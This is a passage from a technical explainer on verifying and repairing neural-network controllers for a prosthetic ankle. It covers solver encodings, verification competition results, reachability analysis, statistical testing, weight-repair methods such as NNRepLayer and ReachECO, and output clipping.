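$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le z - l(1 - \varphi), \qquad h \le u\varphi, \qquad \varphi \in \{0, 1\} .$$

The inequalities force $h = z$ when $\varphi = 1$ (the unit is on) and $h = 0$ when $\varphi = 0$. This switch works like the one that set the side of the forbidden band of ankle angles. The rest of the network is linear, so a mixed-integer solver, which handles linear inequalities with some whole-number variables, can search for the largest $y$. For the small network, it finds exactly 20.

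This method needs one switch for every unit that could be either on or off within the input set. The small network has two switches and four combinations. The ankle policy has 96 units, so it has up to $2^{96}$ combinations, or about $8 \times 10^{28}$. Solvers do not have to try them all, but the search can still take too long. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) note in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* that verifying a neural network is NP-complete, meaning no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

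If interval arithmetic shows that $z$ is always positive or always negative, the unit needs no switch. Interval arithmetic also supplies $l$ and $u$, which, as Majd and colleagues point out, should be as tight as possible. Solvers usually begin by letting each $\varphi$ take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a quick upper bound on $y$. With $l = -2$ and $u = 2$, that bound is 30 for the small network. With $l = -100$ and $u = 100$, which are equally valid, it is 1,010, and the solver must search much more.

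The bound of 30 is equivalent to replacing each ReLU with the straight line $h \le z/2 + 1$. When the two lines are added, $x_2$ cancels out, which interval arithmetic misses. Many leading verifiers combine linear bounds like these with splitting the problem into pieces, a procedure called branch and bound. For the small network, the verifier could halve the range of $x_1$. The lower half gives $y \le 13.3$, which is within the limit, but the upper half gives 26.7, which is above it. Halving the upper half again gives 18 and 24, so three pieces are enough to prove the limit, instead of five. Verifiers can also split on whether a unit is on or off, which tends to suit networks with many inputs.

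### How large a network the tools can handle

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and the 2026 competition included thirteen tools (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The winner of the main part in 2026, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems with either a proof or a counterexample. The table shows the best result by any one tool on five groups of problems.

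| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 of 12 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Image classifiers with 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| A very large image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

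The number of parameters in a network does not reliably indicate how hard its verification problems are. The problems for the largest network concern small changes to one picture at a time, in some cases to a single pixel. The collision-avoidance networks have only 300 units, but their problems originally took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all of these problems within a time limit of less than two minutes per problem.

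The sentence classifiers are closest in size to the ankle policy, which has 3,457 parameters and forty inputs. Two tools settled all 1,080 verification problems for these classifiers within 20 seconds each, and 662 of the answers were counterexamples. A proof of the ankle policy's global bound therefore looks feasible. The main doubt is that the bound has to cover the full range of every sensor reading, a wider input set than the box around variations of one sentence that each classifier problem covers.

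A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. In the main part of the competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that Ladner and colleagues counted as incorrect. The winner was among them, with one incorrect answer. The count includes reported violations without a valid counterexample, which waste an engineer's time but do not make a bad controller look safe. A bug that produced such reports probably caused most of the 955 errors by Agate, a new tool.

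Calling a false property proved is the dangerous mistake, and it is harder to catch. On one group of 200 image problems, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, while the next best tool reported 123. The competition recorded no errors for ACT on this group, but the proposers had removed most problems with known counterexamples, so a false proof could have gone unnoticed. Ladner and colleagues eventually aim to require tools to output proofs that another program can check.

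Vibecheck came second and had no recorded errors in the main part of the competition. Two researchers created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

### From inputs to trajectories

A proof that every command is at most 24 degrees does not show that the joint stays below 24 degrees. To show that, a verifier has to follow the closed loop. It starts with a set of possible states, then computes which commands the policy could send from them and which states the device could be in one step later. Repeating this gives the reachable set, which contains every state the system could reach.

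Calculating the exact reachable set is rarely possible, so verifiers calculate an over-approximation, a larger set that is certain to contain it. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) defines a controller as certified safe to a horizon of $H$ steps if this larger set contains no unsafe state during those steps. The definition includes the states that the system passes through between commands.

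A simplified ankle shows both how this works and how it can fail. Suppose the joint moves halfway to its target in each step, and the wearer's push then shifts it by up to 2 degrees in either direction. If the joint is at $q$, the policy sends the target $10 - q$. The next angle is

$$q^+ = q + \tfrac12\big((10 - q) - q\big) + w = 5 + w, \qquad -2 \le w \le 2 .$$

From any starting angle between 0 and 10 degrees, the joint is between 3 and 7 degrees after one step and stays in that range forever.

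A verifier that uses plain intervals misses the cancellation. The joint's starting angle and the target are both between 0 and 10 degrees, so it calculates that the next angle is between −2 and 12. After two steps the range is −4 to 14, and it keeps growing by 2 degrees at each end with every step. After seven steps it is −14 to 24, which is just within the ankle's limits, but after eight it is −16 to 26, which exceeds them. The verifier can therefore certify a safe controller for only seven steps, or 0.07 seconds at 100 commands a second.

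A more precise verifier can prove safety for all time. If it tracks how the target depends on the joint's angle, it computes a range of 3 to 7 degrees after the first step. This range lies inside the starting range of 0 to 10 degrees, so every later range must too. Kresse and colleagues call this an inductive fixed point, and it means the verifier has found an invariant set.

When a proof fails, the controller may be unsafe or the over-approximation may be too loose. One of the problems on which Sasaki and colleagues compared tools is a double pendulum with a neural network controller. CORA returned "unknown" after six seconds. CROWN-Reach proved the same controller safe in 67 seconds by cutting the starting set into 225 pieces, and JuliaReach proved it safe in 14 minutes with 72 pieces.

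Better tools will not remove this uncertainty altogether. Kresse and colleagues point out that exact reachability is undecidable for sufficiently general hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches. This means no program can give the right answer for every such system. Walking is hybrid because the forces on the leg change abruptly when the foot lands, but a particular model of walking may still be simple enough to verify.

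### What closed-loop tools can prove

The controllers in Sasaki and colleagues' 2026 comparison are much smaller than the largest networks that verifiers handle in isolation. None has more than a thousand units, five hidden layers or twelve inputs. The ankle policy has 96 units, well within this range, but its forty inputs exceed it.

In the easiest problem, a car must keep a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead slows down. All four tools proved this in about three seconds or less. A drone with twelve state variables was much harder. CORA took 33 seconds to prove that the drone reaches its target height and stays there, and CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes. JuliaReach could prove it only after shrinking each side of the starting set to a hundredth of its length, although simulations suggested that the controller was correct.

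For two of the twelve problems, every tool that tried the full version failed. In one, a spacecraft approaches another and must obey a speed limit that depends on the distance between them. CORA's simulations looked stable, but its over-approximation grew uncontrollably. In the other, a cart balances a pole for ten seconds with a control step of 0.02 seconds. CORA proved this only for a smaller starting set. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that frequent control steps make the bounds looser, because each step can add a little error.

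This is discouraging for a prosthesis. The drone problem runs for 50 control steps, which for an ankle at 100 commands a second would be half a second, or about half a stride. The pole problem runs for 500, or five seconds at the same rate. A proof for a whole walk would need an inductive fixed point. It would also have to allow for the wearer, and none of the test problems includes a person attached to the machine. The closest is an aircraft problem in which a pilot chooses among at most three accelerations at each step, and the tools applied to it simplified the problem by fixing the rule for choosing in advance.

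The training method can make a network easier to verify. Two controllers in the comparison steer a robot around an obstacle. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other was trained on whole sets of possible states instead of single points. CORA verified the first in 412 seconds and the second in 2.3 seconds.

Any closed-loop proof also depends on the model of the system. Three tools proved that the controller of a single pendulum meets its requirement, while a fourth, immrax, found that it does not. The three used the specified model, in which the controller holds each command for 0.05 seconds, but immrax can only handle a controller that responds continuously. If such a small difference in timing can reverse the result, errors in a model of a leg could too.

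The same twelve problems were used in 2025, and the results have hardly changed since then, apart from faster running times for JuliaReach.

### Counting violations instead

Testing avoids the need for a model, since an engineer can record what the real device does with a real person. If a fraction $p$ of commands breaks the limit, the probability that $n$ independent samples all pass is $(1 - p)^n$. Suppose 2,000 samples contain no violations. Setting

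$$(1 - p)^{2000} = 0.05$$

gives $p = 0.0015$. At 95 per cent confidence, the violation rate could therefore be as high as 0.15 per cent. That sounds low, but at 100 commands a second it is one violation every seven seconds. To show that violations occur at most once an hour, an engineer would need about 1.1 million independent samples without one.

Samples from a walk are not independent. At 100 a second, 2,000 successive samples are just 20 seconds of walking, or about 20 strides by one person. Successive windows of readings overlap almost completely, and one stride on a treadmill is much like another. The conclusion depends heavily on what counts as a separate observation:

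| Unit of observation | Number in the test | Highest rate compatible with no violations, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Command | 2,000 | 0.15% of commands |
| Stride | 20 | 14% of strides |
| Person | 1 | 95% of people |

The last row addresses whether the device will be safe for other people, and it shows that a test on one person provides almost no evidence about that. Eight people tried the hip exoskeleton described at the start. Even a test on that many people with no violations would be compatible with violations in 31 per cent of users.

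Conformal prediction, a statistical method that two of the tools in the 2026 competition offer, has a similar weakness. In its simplest form, it records the highest command among $n$ samples. If the next sample comes from the same source and could equally well have appeared anywhere in the sequence, the probability that its command exceeds that maximum is at most $1/(n+1)$. For 2,000 samples, this bound is 0.05 per cent. The method treats the network as a black box, so it scales to networks too large for a proof. But the guarantee applies only to new samples from the same source, so samples from a week of level walking do not support a guarantee for a first attempt at stairs.

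Searching deliberately for bad inputs is usually more efficient than sampling at random, but a failed search is weak evidence of safety. One group of 60 problems in the 2026 competition includes counterexamples that its designers made hard to find. The winning tool found 45 counterexamples, while SuperSimple, a basic tool that follows the network's gradient, found none.

SobolBox, another entrant, goes further and declares a property true if a thorough search finds no counterexample. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. They were often right, and the tool correctly settled all 60 problems about an aircraft taxiing controller. On 21 problems about image generators with only five inputs, it made two errors, presumably by declaring properties true when stronger tools had found counterexamples.

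### A rehabilitation robot in simulation

Fakouri and Keymasi-Khalaji are unusually careful to distinguish passing a test from having a guarantee. In *Simulation-Based Evaluation of Residual DDPG-Augmented Computed Torque Control* (2026), they simulated a robot that moves a patient's leg with three cables. A conventional controller calculates the main joint torques from a model of the leg. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning adds corrections of at most 5 Nm at the hip, 3 Nm at the knee and 2 Nm at the ankle.

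In a test with an inaccurate model and random disturbances, the correction reduced the average (root-mean-square) error in the leg's position from 22 to 13 millimetres. The researchers then had the robot follow a circular path instead of the one used in training, and checked each joint against its limits every hundredth of a second for ten seconds. A joint was outside its limits in 44 of these roughly 3,000 checks with the conventional controller alone, and in 101 with the learned correction.

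Limiting the correction's size therefore did not keep the joints in range. A few newton-metres can push a joint over its limit if it is already close. In a separate replay of the circular path, the violation count was 47 without the correction and 102 with it. Fading out the correction as the knee approached its limits apparently brought the count back to 47, so the remaining violations occur even without the network.

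When Fakouri and Keymasi-Khalaji trained further networks, they selected candidates in one set of tests by requiring a ten-second run with no sampled violations. They state that completing the run does not prove that the limits hold in continuous time, and that counts of sampled violations are not a formal safety certificate. The study involved no hardware or patients, and they claim no guarantee of physical safety.

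They also repeated some tests with ten different random disturbances. Even if no joint passed its limit in any of the ten runs, 26 per cent of such disturbances could still push one past it, assuming the disturbances are independent. That figure applies only to the simulated leg.

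## Changing the network's weights so that the limits hold

Suppose a verifier finds sensor readings for which the ankle policy sends a command of 30 degrees, six above its limit. One response is repair, which means changing the trained network to satisfy the limit while preserving the rest of its behaviour as far as possible. The simplest way to attempt this is to train the network further.

### Fine-tuning on corrected examples

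To fine-tune a network, an engineer collects the readings that produced bad commands, pairs each one with a permitted command, and trains the network a little further on these corrected examples. To retrain it, the engineer adds the corrected examples to all the original data and trains from scratch.

Neither method guarantees the limit, even on the corrected examples themselves. Training reduces the total error across the examples, and a command can be close to its corrected value and still be on the wrong side of the limit. A policy with a single adjustable weight shows how this happens. Let the command be $y = wh$, where $h$ is the output of a hidden unit, and suppose the original training has set $w = 12$. At an ordinary moment of walking, $h = 1$ and the command is 12 degrees, which is right. At an unusual moment, $h = 2.5$ and the command is 30. The engineer relabels the unusual moment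 as 24 and trains on both. The squared error is

$$(w - 12)^2 + (2.5w - 24)^2 ,$$

which is smallest at $w = 9.93$. The command at the unusual moment is then 24.8 degrees, still over the limit, and further training can't help because the error is already at its minimum.

Relabelling the unusual moment as 23 would bring the command down to 23.97, just inside the limit, but the engineer would have to find that label by trial and error. Training on the unusual moment alone would remove the conflict, but then nothing would keep the ordinary command near 12.

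Majd and colleagues add that the right labels may not exist yet, so the engineer may have to collect more data. In their own comparison, they labelled the bad samples by hand and trained the network until all of them satisfied the limit. The limit then holds on those samples, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on them. But nobody can guarantee beforehand that training will succeed, or that it won't spoil commands that were fine.

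### NNRepLayer

Majd and colleagues' own method, NNRepLayer, makes the limit a condition that any acceptable set of weights must meet. It works as follows:

1. The engineer chooses one layer of the network. Its weights and constants become unknowns, and all the other layers stay as they are.
2. The engineer collects repair samples, some of which break the limit and some of which do not. These are fixed lists of readings, so the layers before the chosen one produce fixed numbers for each sample.
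3. For every repair sample that the limit covers, the method adds the limit $\Psi(y_n, x_n)$ as a hard constraint, where $x_n$ is the sample and $y_n$ is the repaired network's command.
4. A solver looks for the weights that satisfy all these constraints and make the following sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_n (y_n - t_n)^2 + \delta .$$

Here $t_n$ is the original target for sample $n$, and $\delta$ is the largest change to any single weight or constant. The targets are allowed to break the limit, so nobody has to correct them. The squared errors cover all the samples while $\delta$ is a single change, so $\delta$ probably has little influence unless several solutions fit the data almost equally well.

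Freeing two layers would multiply unknown weights by each other, making the problem much harder. With one free layer, the main difficulty is the ReLUs, which the method encodes with on-off switches like those in a verifier. Freeing the last hidden layer of the ankle policy gives 1,056 unknown weights and constants. Each sample needs up to 32 switches, so 150 samples need up to 4,800.

In the one-weight example, the constraint is $2.5w \le 24$ and the solution is $w = 9.6$. The command at the unusual moment is now 24 degrees, although its target is still 30. The command at the ordinary moment falls from 12 to 9.6, although it needed no correction. A layer with a thousand weights gives the solver many more ways to correct one command without changing others, but such side effects are still possible.

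The theorem about NNRepLayer guarantees that if the solver finds weights that satisfy the constraints, the limit holds on every repair sample. This follows directly because the constraints include the limit on each sample. The weights don't have to be the best possible, so an engineer can stop the solver early and keep the guarantee. The theorem assumes that the solver makes no numerical errors. It doesn't guarantee that suitable weights exist or that the limit holds for readings outside the repair samples.

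### How well repair carried over to other readings

Majd and colleagues therefore tested the repaired networks on readings outside the list. They used 150 samples for repair and another 2,000 for testing, and averaged the results over 50 runs. They compared NNRepLayer with fine-tuning, retraining and REASSURE, a method by Fu and Li.

*Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) describes REASSURE, which keeps the original weights and adds small patch networks. The patches correct the output throughout the linear region around a faulty input, where the same units stay on. A further component makes the correction fade quickly to zero outside that region. Fu and Li prove that the patched network satisfies the specification and that, if the fade is steep enough, no correct region becomes incorrect. This guarantee is wider than NNRepLayer's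 because it covers a whole region around each faulty sample.

In each cell of the table, the first figure is the percentage of violating samples that the method repaired. The second is the percentage of test samples that satisfied the limit before the repair and broke it afterwards.

| Method | Global bound | Rate bound | Conditional constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNRepLayer | 99 / 0.09 | 98 / 0.19 | 93 / 0.11 |
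| Retraining | 98 / 0.65 | 98 / 0.28 | 76 / 0.12 |
| Fine-tuning | 97 / 0.95 | 88 / 2.47 | 72 / 0.27 |
| REASSURE | 97 / 0 | 19 / 85 | No solution |

NNRepLayer's repair rates must have been measured partly on samples outside the repair set, because the theorem guarantees a rate of 100 per cent on the repair set itself. The rates are high but are not guarantees. Under the conditional constraint, about one in fourteen of the samples that broke the limit before repair still broke it afterwards.

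For the global bound, the methods differ mainly in how many new violations they cause. Of the 2,000 test samples, about two that had met the bound violated it after NNRepLayer's changes, compared with 13 after retraining and 19 after fine-tuning. Even NNRepLayer's rate of 0.09 per cent would matter on a leg, because if the test samples are typical of walking, it means one new violation every 11 seconds at 100 commands a second. Clipping the output at the limit would also enforce this bound. For the rate bound, retraining did about as well as NNRepLayer, and the small gap between them is well within the variation from run to run.

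NNRepLayer has its clearest advantage under the conditional constraint, where it repaired 93 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for retraining and 72 per cent for fine-tuning. Majd and colleagues describe the drop for the two training methods as almost 30 per cent, but their figures show drops of 17 and 21 percentage points. NNRepLayer was the slowest method, taking about eight minutes on average for this constraint, compared with 18 seconds for fine-tuning.

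REASSURE's very poor result on the rate bound does not refute Fu and Li's theorem, which may not cover this case. Their specification pairs a set of inputs with a set of permitted outputs, whereas the commands that a rate bound permits depend on the previous command. The steep fade at the edge of a patch also makes the command change abruptly, which makes a rate bound harder to meet. Majd and colleagues contacted Fu and Li to check that they had set the problem up correctly. They also found that REASSURE produced large commands in the regions it repaired, even under the global bound.

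### The conditional constraint on a whole set of inputs

The conditional constraint is likely to cause trouble whichever method changes the weights. It forbids ankle commands between 1 and 3 degrees while the thigh is between −2 and −0.5 degrees. Suppose that, with the thigh in this range, one set of readings gives a command of 0.5 degrees and another gives 3.5. A ReLU network's output changes continuously, so as the readings move in a straight line from the first set to the second, the command must pass through 2. The thigh stays in range along the whole line, so if the limit covers every reading on it, the network breaks the limit somewhere.

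A ReLU network can therefore satisfy this limit over a full box of readings only if its command stays on one side of the band, either never above 1 degree or never below 3, whenever the thigh is in range. The thigh normally passes through such a range twice in a stride, once swinging forwards and once moving back, and the ankle may need a different angle each time. Repairing a list of samples does not expose this problem, because the command can cross the band between samples. A designer could avoid the problem by dividing the input set into separate pieces, for instance by leaving out readings in which the thigh is almost still, but the guarantee would then not cover those readings.

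Another solution is a network whose output can jump. *ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) adds two components to an ordinary network: a classifier that estimates which permitted set is nearest to the proposed output, and a projection layer that moves the output to the nearest point of that set. If applied to the ankle, this network could switch a command from 1 to 3 degrees without passing through 2. The limit holds for any weights, during and after training, provided at least one permitted set is never empty.

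Chung and Kousik chose this design partly because repair guided by a verifier is not guaranteed to succeed. They tested it only on double integrators, in which the controller sets the acceleration of a moving point. The braking condition simplifies the joint's motion in the same way, but a leg's motion is much more complex.

### When the solver finds no answer, or takes all night

Majd and colleagues also tried adjusting only the output layer, but the solver found no feasible weights for the rate bound or the conditional constraint. The failure on the rate bound is unsurprising, because the output layer has only 33 adjustable numbers and receives the previous command only after the frozen layers have mixed it with other inputs.

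The result for the conditional constraint is puzzling because a feasible solution exists. If every weight and the constant in the output layer were zero, the command would always be 0 degrees, which satisfies this constraint on every sample, although nobody could walk well with such a policy. The solver must have been working under some further restriction, possibly the limited range around the original weights that Majd and colleagues assume when they calculate bounds for the ReLUs.

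Larger networks take much longer to repair. Majd and colleagues used 1,000 samples to repair a network with 256 units in each hidden layer. They stopped the solver after ten hours and used the best solution it had found, which repaired all the violating samples. When the solver could change the last hidden layer, the problem had about 66,000 unknown weights and constants and up to 256,000 switches.

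Repair can also be limited to some of the units in a layer. In a network with 64 units per layer, repairing ten well-chosen units took 30 minutes instead of six hours and gave nearly as good a result. However, those ten units were identified by first solving a version of the full problem, so this doesn't yet save time for someone starting fresh. Some random choices of ten units had no solution.

In the ten-minute walking test, with one healthy volunteer in the ankle bypass, the commands stayed within both the global bound and the rate bound of 2. Majd and colleagues tested the conditional constraint only offline. They do not report how often the unrepaired policy broke the limits on the device, so it is unclear how much the repair contributed to this result.

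### Repair and verification in a loop

A verifier can extend the guarantee from a list of samples to a whole set of inputs. Majd and colleagues propose that, after NNRepLayer repairs the network, a sound verifier should search the input set for readings that still break the limit. NNRepLayer uses any it finds as new repair samples, and the two steps repeat until the verifier finds none. The limit then holds throughout the input set.

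They tried this on the global bound, and after three rounds the bound held throughout a neighbourhood of radius 1 around every sample. Three rounds is encouragingly few, but the result covers only the neighbourhoods of chosen samples. It doesn't show that the loop ever ended with a proof for the full range of every sensor.

As printed, the loop passes only the newly found violations to NNRepLayer in each round, so a repair can undo the previous one. The network could alternate between two faults forever. Keeping all the earlier samples on the list is an easy fix, but the solver's problem then grows every round.

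Even with a complete list, the loop might never end. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) gives a simple example. A model with one adjustable number $\theta$ computes $\theta - x$ for inputs $x$ between 0 and 1. The output must never be negative, so the correct repair is $\theta = 1$. The repair step always picks the smallest $\theta$ that works for the inputs found so far.

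Starting from $\theta = 0$, suppose the verifier returns the input 1/6. The repair step sets $\theta = 1/6$. The verifier then returns 1/4, then 3/10, then 1/3, and so on, following the formula

$$x_N = \frac12 - \frac{1}{N+2} .$$

Each of these inputs is a genuine violation, and each repair removes the corresponding violation. But $\theta$ only approaches 1/2 and never gets near 1. A verifier that returned the worst violation would have returned $x = 1$ first, and one repair would have been enough.

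Boetius and colleagues prove that a repair loop using the worst violation always ends for linear models and single ReLU units. For whole neural networks, they show that it may run forever if the input set is unbounded. They leave open the case of bounded input sets, which matters for a robotic ankle with real sensors. Even the proofs for the simpler models require the worst violation, but most available verifiers stop at the first one they find.

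The loop often works in practice, though some repairs failed when Boetius and colleagues ran it on networks for recognising digits, controlling aircraft, predicting collisions and indexing databases. They found no practical disadvantage in stopping at the first violation instead of searching for the worst one. On the larger networks, stopping early was usually faster overall, because finding the worst violation took more time than it saved by reducing the number of rounds. Running a quick search before the verifier speeds up the loop further. This search can find violations but can't prove there are none, so the verifier is needed only when the search finds nothing.

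The ankle loop can also get stuck if no weights in the chosen layer satisfy the limit on all the samples collected so far. The engineer would then have to adjust a different layer, change the limit or start with a larger network.

### Limiting a predicted pressure

NNRepLayer can restrict only the network's outputs, but a designer may care more about their effect on the wearer. In their 2024 paper, Majd and colleagues limited the pressure under the heel. Their method, SARP (Safety-Aware Repair with Predictive models), adds a second network that uses recent sensor readings and the policy's planned ankle angles to predict the leg's movement and the readings of four heel sensors. The planned angles must keep each predicted pressure below 50 newtons per square centimetre. The paper gives no medical source for that figure.

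The pressure depends on the policy's weights through two networks, so SARP does not use a mixed-integer solver. It uses an augmented Lagrangian, a method that turns a constraint into a penalty and then adjusts how heavily the penalty counts. If $p$ is a predicted pressure, the excess is $g = \max(0, p - 50)$. For a single pressure, training minimises

$$L + \lambda g + \frac{\mu}{2}g^2 ,$$

where $L$ measures how far the policy has moved from the original one. After each round, $\mu$ grows by a fixed factor and $\lambda$ grows in proportion to the remaining excess.

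In the prosthesis experiment, $\mu$ started at 5 and grew fivefold each round. With a predicted pressure of 52, for example, the last term would add 10 to the loss in the first round, 50 in the second and 250 in the third. Eventually, leaving the excess in place adds more to the loss than changing the policy does. The training algorithm doesn't need labels for the right ankle angle, because it can calculate through the predictive network which change in the command would reduce the pressure.

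SARP can change all the layers at once and works with more kinds of network and limit than NNRepLayer. However, it gives up NNRepLayer's hard constraints and returns to gradient descent, which Majd and colleagues had earlier criticised for guaranteeing nothing. Training continues until the constraint holds on every repair sample, but no theorem ensures that it will. If it does, the guarantee covers the predicted pressure on those samples.

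In offline tests, SARP removed at least 99 per cent of the unsafe samples in each of three versions of the task. One version limited how fast the planned angle could change. The other two limited pressure, one with pressure readings among the policy's inputs and one without. On samples that were already safe, the error in the planned ankle angles rose by 2 per cent when the policy received pressure readings and by 30 per cent when it did not.

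One person then walked on the prosthesis. The heel pressure stayed below 50 in both pressure tests, and the rate limit held in a separate test. Of these repair methods, this one has come closest to limiting something that could hurt the wearer. Majd and colleagues say that studies with more people are needed.

If the predictive network underestimates the pressure by 5 newtons per square centimetre, a policy whose predicted pressure is exactly at the limit will exceed it by that amount in reality. The training data came from a healthy person walking without a prosthesis, whose heel may load quite differently from an artificial foot. The policy also plans thirty angles at a time but sends only the first, so most of the predictions are for commands that the next plan will replace.

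Majd and colleagues examined the effect of prediction errors only for a simulated robot driving around a hospital. When its collision predictor was less than 96 per cent accurate, the repaired robot reached its goal in fewer than 90 per cent of runs, though at least 94 per cent of its sampled positions remained safe. A poor predictor harmed performance more than safety in that test, but there is no reason to assume that this would hold for a heel.

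### Repairing a decision made too early to look wrong

All these methods correct the command at the samples where a limit fails or, with SARP, where a prediction fails. If the limit is on the joint's angle, the mistake may lie several steps earlier. In the braking example, a joint moving at 120 degrees per second had to start braking by 16.8 degrees to stay below 24, even though its position was still within the limit. At 100 commands a second, that is six steps before the joint would reach the limit at that speed, and changing only the later commands would not stop it in time.

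ReachECO, the repair method that Kresse and colleagues propose, searches backwards for that moment. It first runs a verifier forwards through the closed loop until some set of states might break the limit, then looks for another command that would avoid the violation. If there is none, it moves back one step and looks for commands that keep the system safe for one step longer, and so on. On the ankle, this search would go back from 24 degrees through 22.8, 21.6 and the rest to 16.8. The method records the commands that work, and a solver then looks for one controller that satisfies all the recorded requirements and stays close to the original.

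The method needs a controller that divides the possible states into a finite number of cells and sends one fixed command in each. Kresse and colleagues used networks that convert exactly into logic circuits. A repair changes the commands in certain cells and leaves the rest unchanged, so it can't cause the unintended changes elsewhere that come from adjusting shared weights.

This restriction makes strong guarantees possible. If ReachECO returns a repaired controller, no path from the starting states reaches an unsafe state, either within a stated number of steps or ever. Unlike the loop with NNRepLayer, the search always ends, though it may return "unknown". It finds a repair if one exists among the commands it searches, the verifier's approximations are tight enough to confirm it, and the solver doesn't run out of time.

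Kresse and colleagues tested ReachECO on three simulated systems:

| System | Controllers repaired or certified | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another car | 5 of 5 | About 19 seconds each | Safe for all time |
| Spacecraft docking | 3 of 3 | 15 to 65 minutes | Safe until docked |
| Car avoiding two obstacles | 1 of 1 | 42 seconds | Passed verification after changes to 39 cells |

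Before the repair, the obstacle-avoiding car completed 1,000 simulated runs without a violation, but the verifier found a possible violation after three steps. Some of the repaired cells lay where the car almost never went. ReachECO may therefore have corrected rare faults that the simulations missed, or it may have changed harmless commands because the verifier was too conservative.

Kresse and colleagues also compared ReachECO with fine-tuning in the car-following test. When they gave each method the states that make a collision unavoidable, fine-tuning in a loop with a verifier produced controllers that passed, but it changed about 97 per cent of the controller, against 8 per cent for ReachECO. Another fine-tuning method, which was given only the definition of a collision, never produced a controller that was safe in every test run.

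Knowing the unavoidable collisions in advance also cut ReachECO's running time from 163 seconds to 3 on a smaller version of the problem. An engineer could supply the same kind of information for a single ankle joint, because the braking condition identifies the states from which the joint can't stop in time.

Nobody has yet tried ReachECO on a device worn by a person, and doing so would be difficult. The ankle policy is a ReLU network, so its designers would have to train a different kind of controller. The test systems have few state variables, and Kresse and colleagues name larger systems as the most important challenge. Searching many steps back also takes a lot of computation. The biggest obstacle is that the method needs a model that covers everything the system might do, which for a prosthesis includes everything the wearer might do.

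### A new limit after the device is in use

A limit may also change after the network has passed verification. For example, a clinician might decide that a patient should avoid a posture nobody had worried about before. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this kind of change, though its examples are new obstacles in a robot's surroundings.

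Their method starts from a barrier certificate, a function $B$ of the state that proves the closed loop safe. It must satisfy three conditions, where $x^+$ is the state one step after $x$ and $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1:

$$\begin{aligned}
B(x) &\le 0 && \text{for every starting state,}\\
B(x) &> 0 && \text{for every unsafe state,}\\
B(x^+) &\le \lambda B(x) && \text{for every state that is not unsafe.}
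\end{aligned}$$

If $B$ is zero or negative now, the last condition keeps it zero or negative at the next step. The states with $B \le 0$ therefore form an invariant set that contains no unsafe states. If a new unsafe region overlaps this set, the old certificate no longer proves that the system avoids that region.

Lv and colleagues enclose the new unsafe region in a box and change the policy and the certificate only inside it. The certificate is a neural network, and they first change only its last layer. If this works, the policy was already avoiding the new region and only the certificate needed to change. If it fails, they also adjust the policy, and as a last resort they retrain both. A final check confirms that the old and new certificates are compatible wherever the system can cross the edge of the box. If the check succeeds, the system never enters the old unsafe regions or the new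 one.

The tests used four small simulated control problems, including a pendulum and a car that has to climb a hill, with five obstacles added to each. The method succeeded every time. The first obstacle usually took the longest to handle. For the pendulum it took about 15 minutes, and the next two took under a minute and a half each. In most cases, retraining the whole system did not succeed within its two-hour limit. With all five obstacles added, the repaired policies earned on average 16.2 per cent less reward than the originals.

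In tests with the car and the pendulum, a box at 60 per cent of the default size was too small to allow a solution, and one at 140 per cent made retraining necessary. Lv and colleagues have not tried the method on a worn device either. The method checks its conditions on a grid of points covering the box, which is practical for a pendulum but not for a policy with forty inputs. To prove that the conditions also hold between those points, it needs known dynamics and a limit on how sharply they can change.

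## Enforcing the limits outside the network

An engineer can enforce the ankle's global bound without changing the network at all. One line of code between the policy and the motor controller is enough:

$$y_{\text{safe}} = \min(24,\ \max(-14,\ y)) .$$

Clipping the network's output at 24 reduces a command of 31 to 24 and leaves a command of 10 unchanged. The bound then holds for every input, including a stumble that nobody recorded, and for every network, so a retrained policy needs no new proof. The code must also handle not-a-number (NaN) outputs, which some clipping functions return unchanged. NNRepLayer, by comparison, left about 1 per cent of the violating samples unrepaired under the same bound, so there seems little reason to rely on repair alone for a global bound.

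A rate limiter is almost as simple. If $p$ is the last command sent to the motor controller, then

$$y_{\text{safe}} = \min(p + \Delta,\ \max(p - \Delta,\ y)) .$$

The limiter stores $p$ itself, so it works even for a network that receives only sensor readings. Engineers also use these simple guards after much more complex controllers. *Toward Interaction Dynamics* (Cao and Tang, 2026) describes a robot arm whose controller solves an optimisation problem 100 times a second. The optimisation already includes torque limits, but the system still clips and rate-limits the result.

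### Where clipping falls short

A policy trained without a filter may work badly with one. Suppose the ankle policy commands a sudden drop of 20 degrees at push-off and the rate bound is 1.5 degrees per sample. The filtered command takes 14 samples, or 0.14 seconds, to complete the drop. That is about a seventh of a stride, so the push comes late even though every command satisfies the bound.

The fifty-input network has a further problem because ten of its inputs are its own past commands. If the program feeds back the raw outputs, they no longer match what the motor controller received. If it feeds back the corrected outputs, the network may receive sequences unlike any in its training data.

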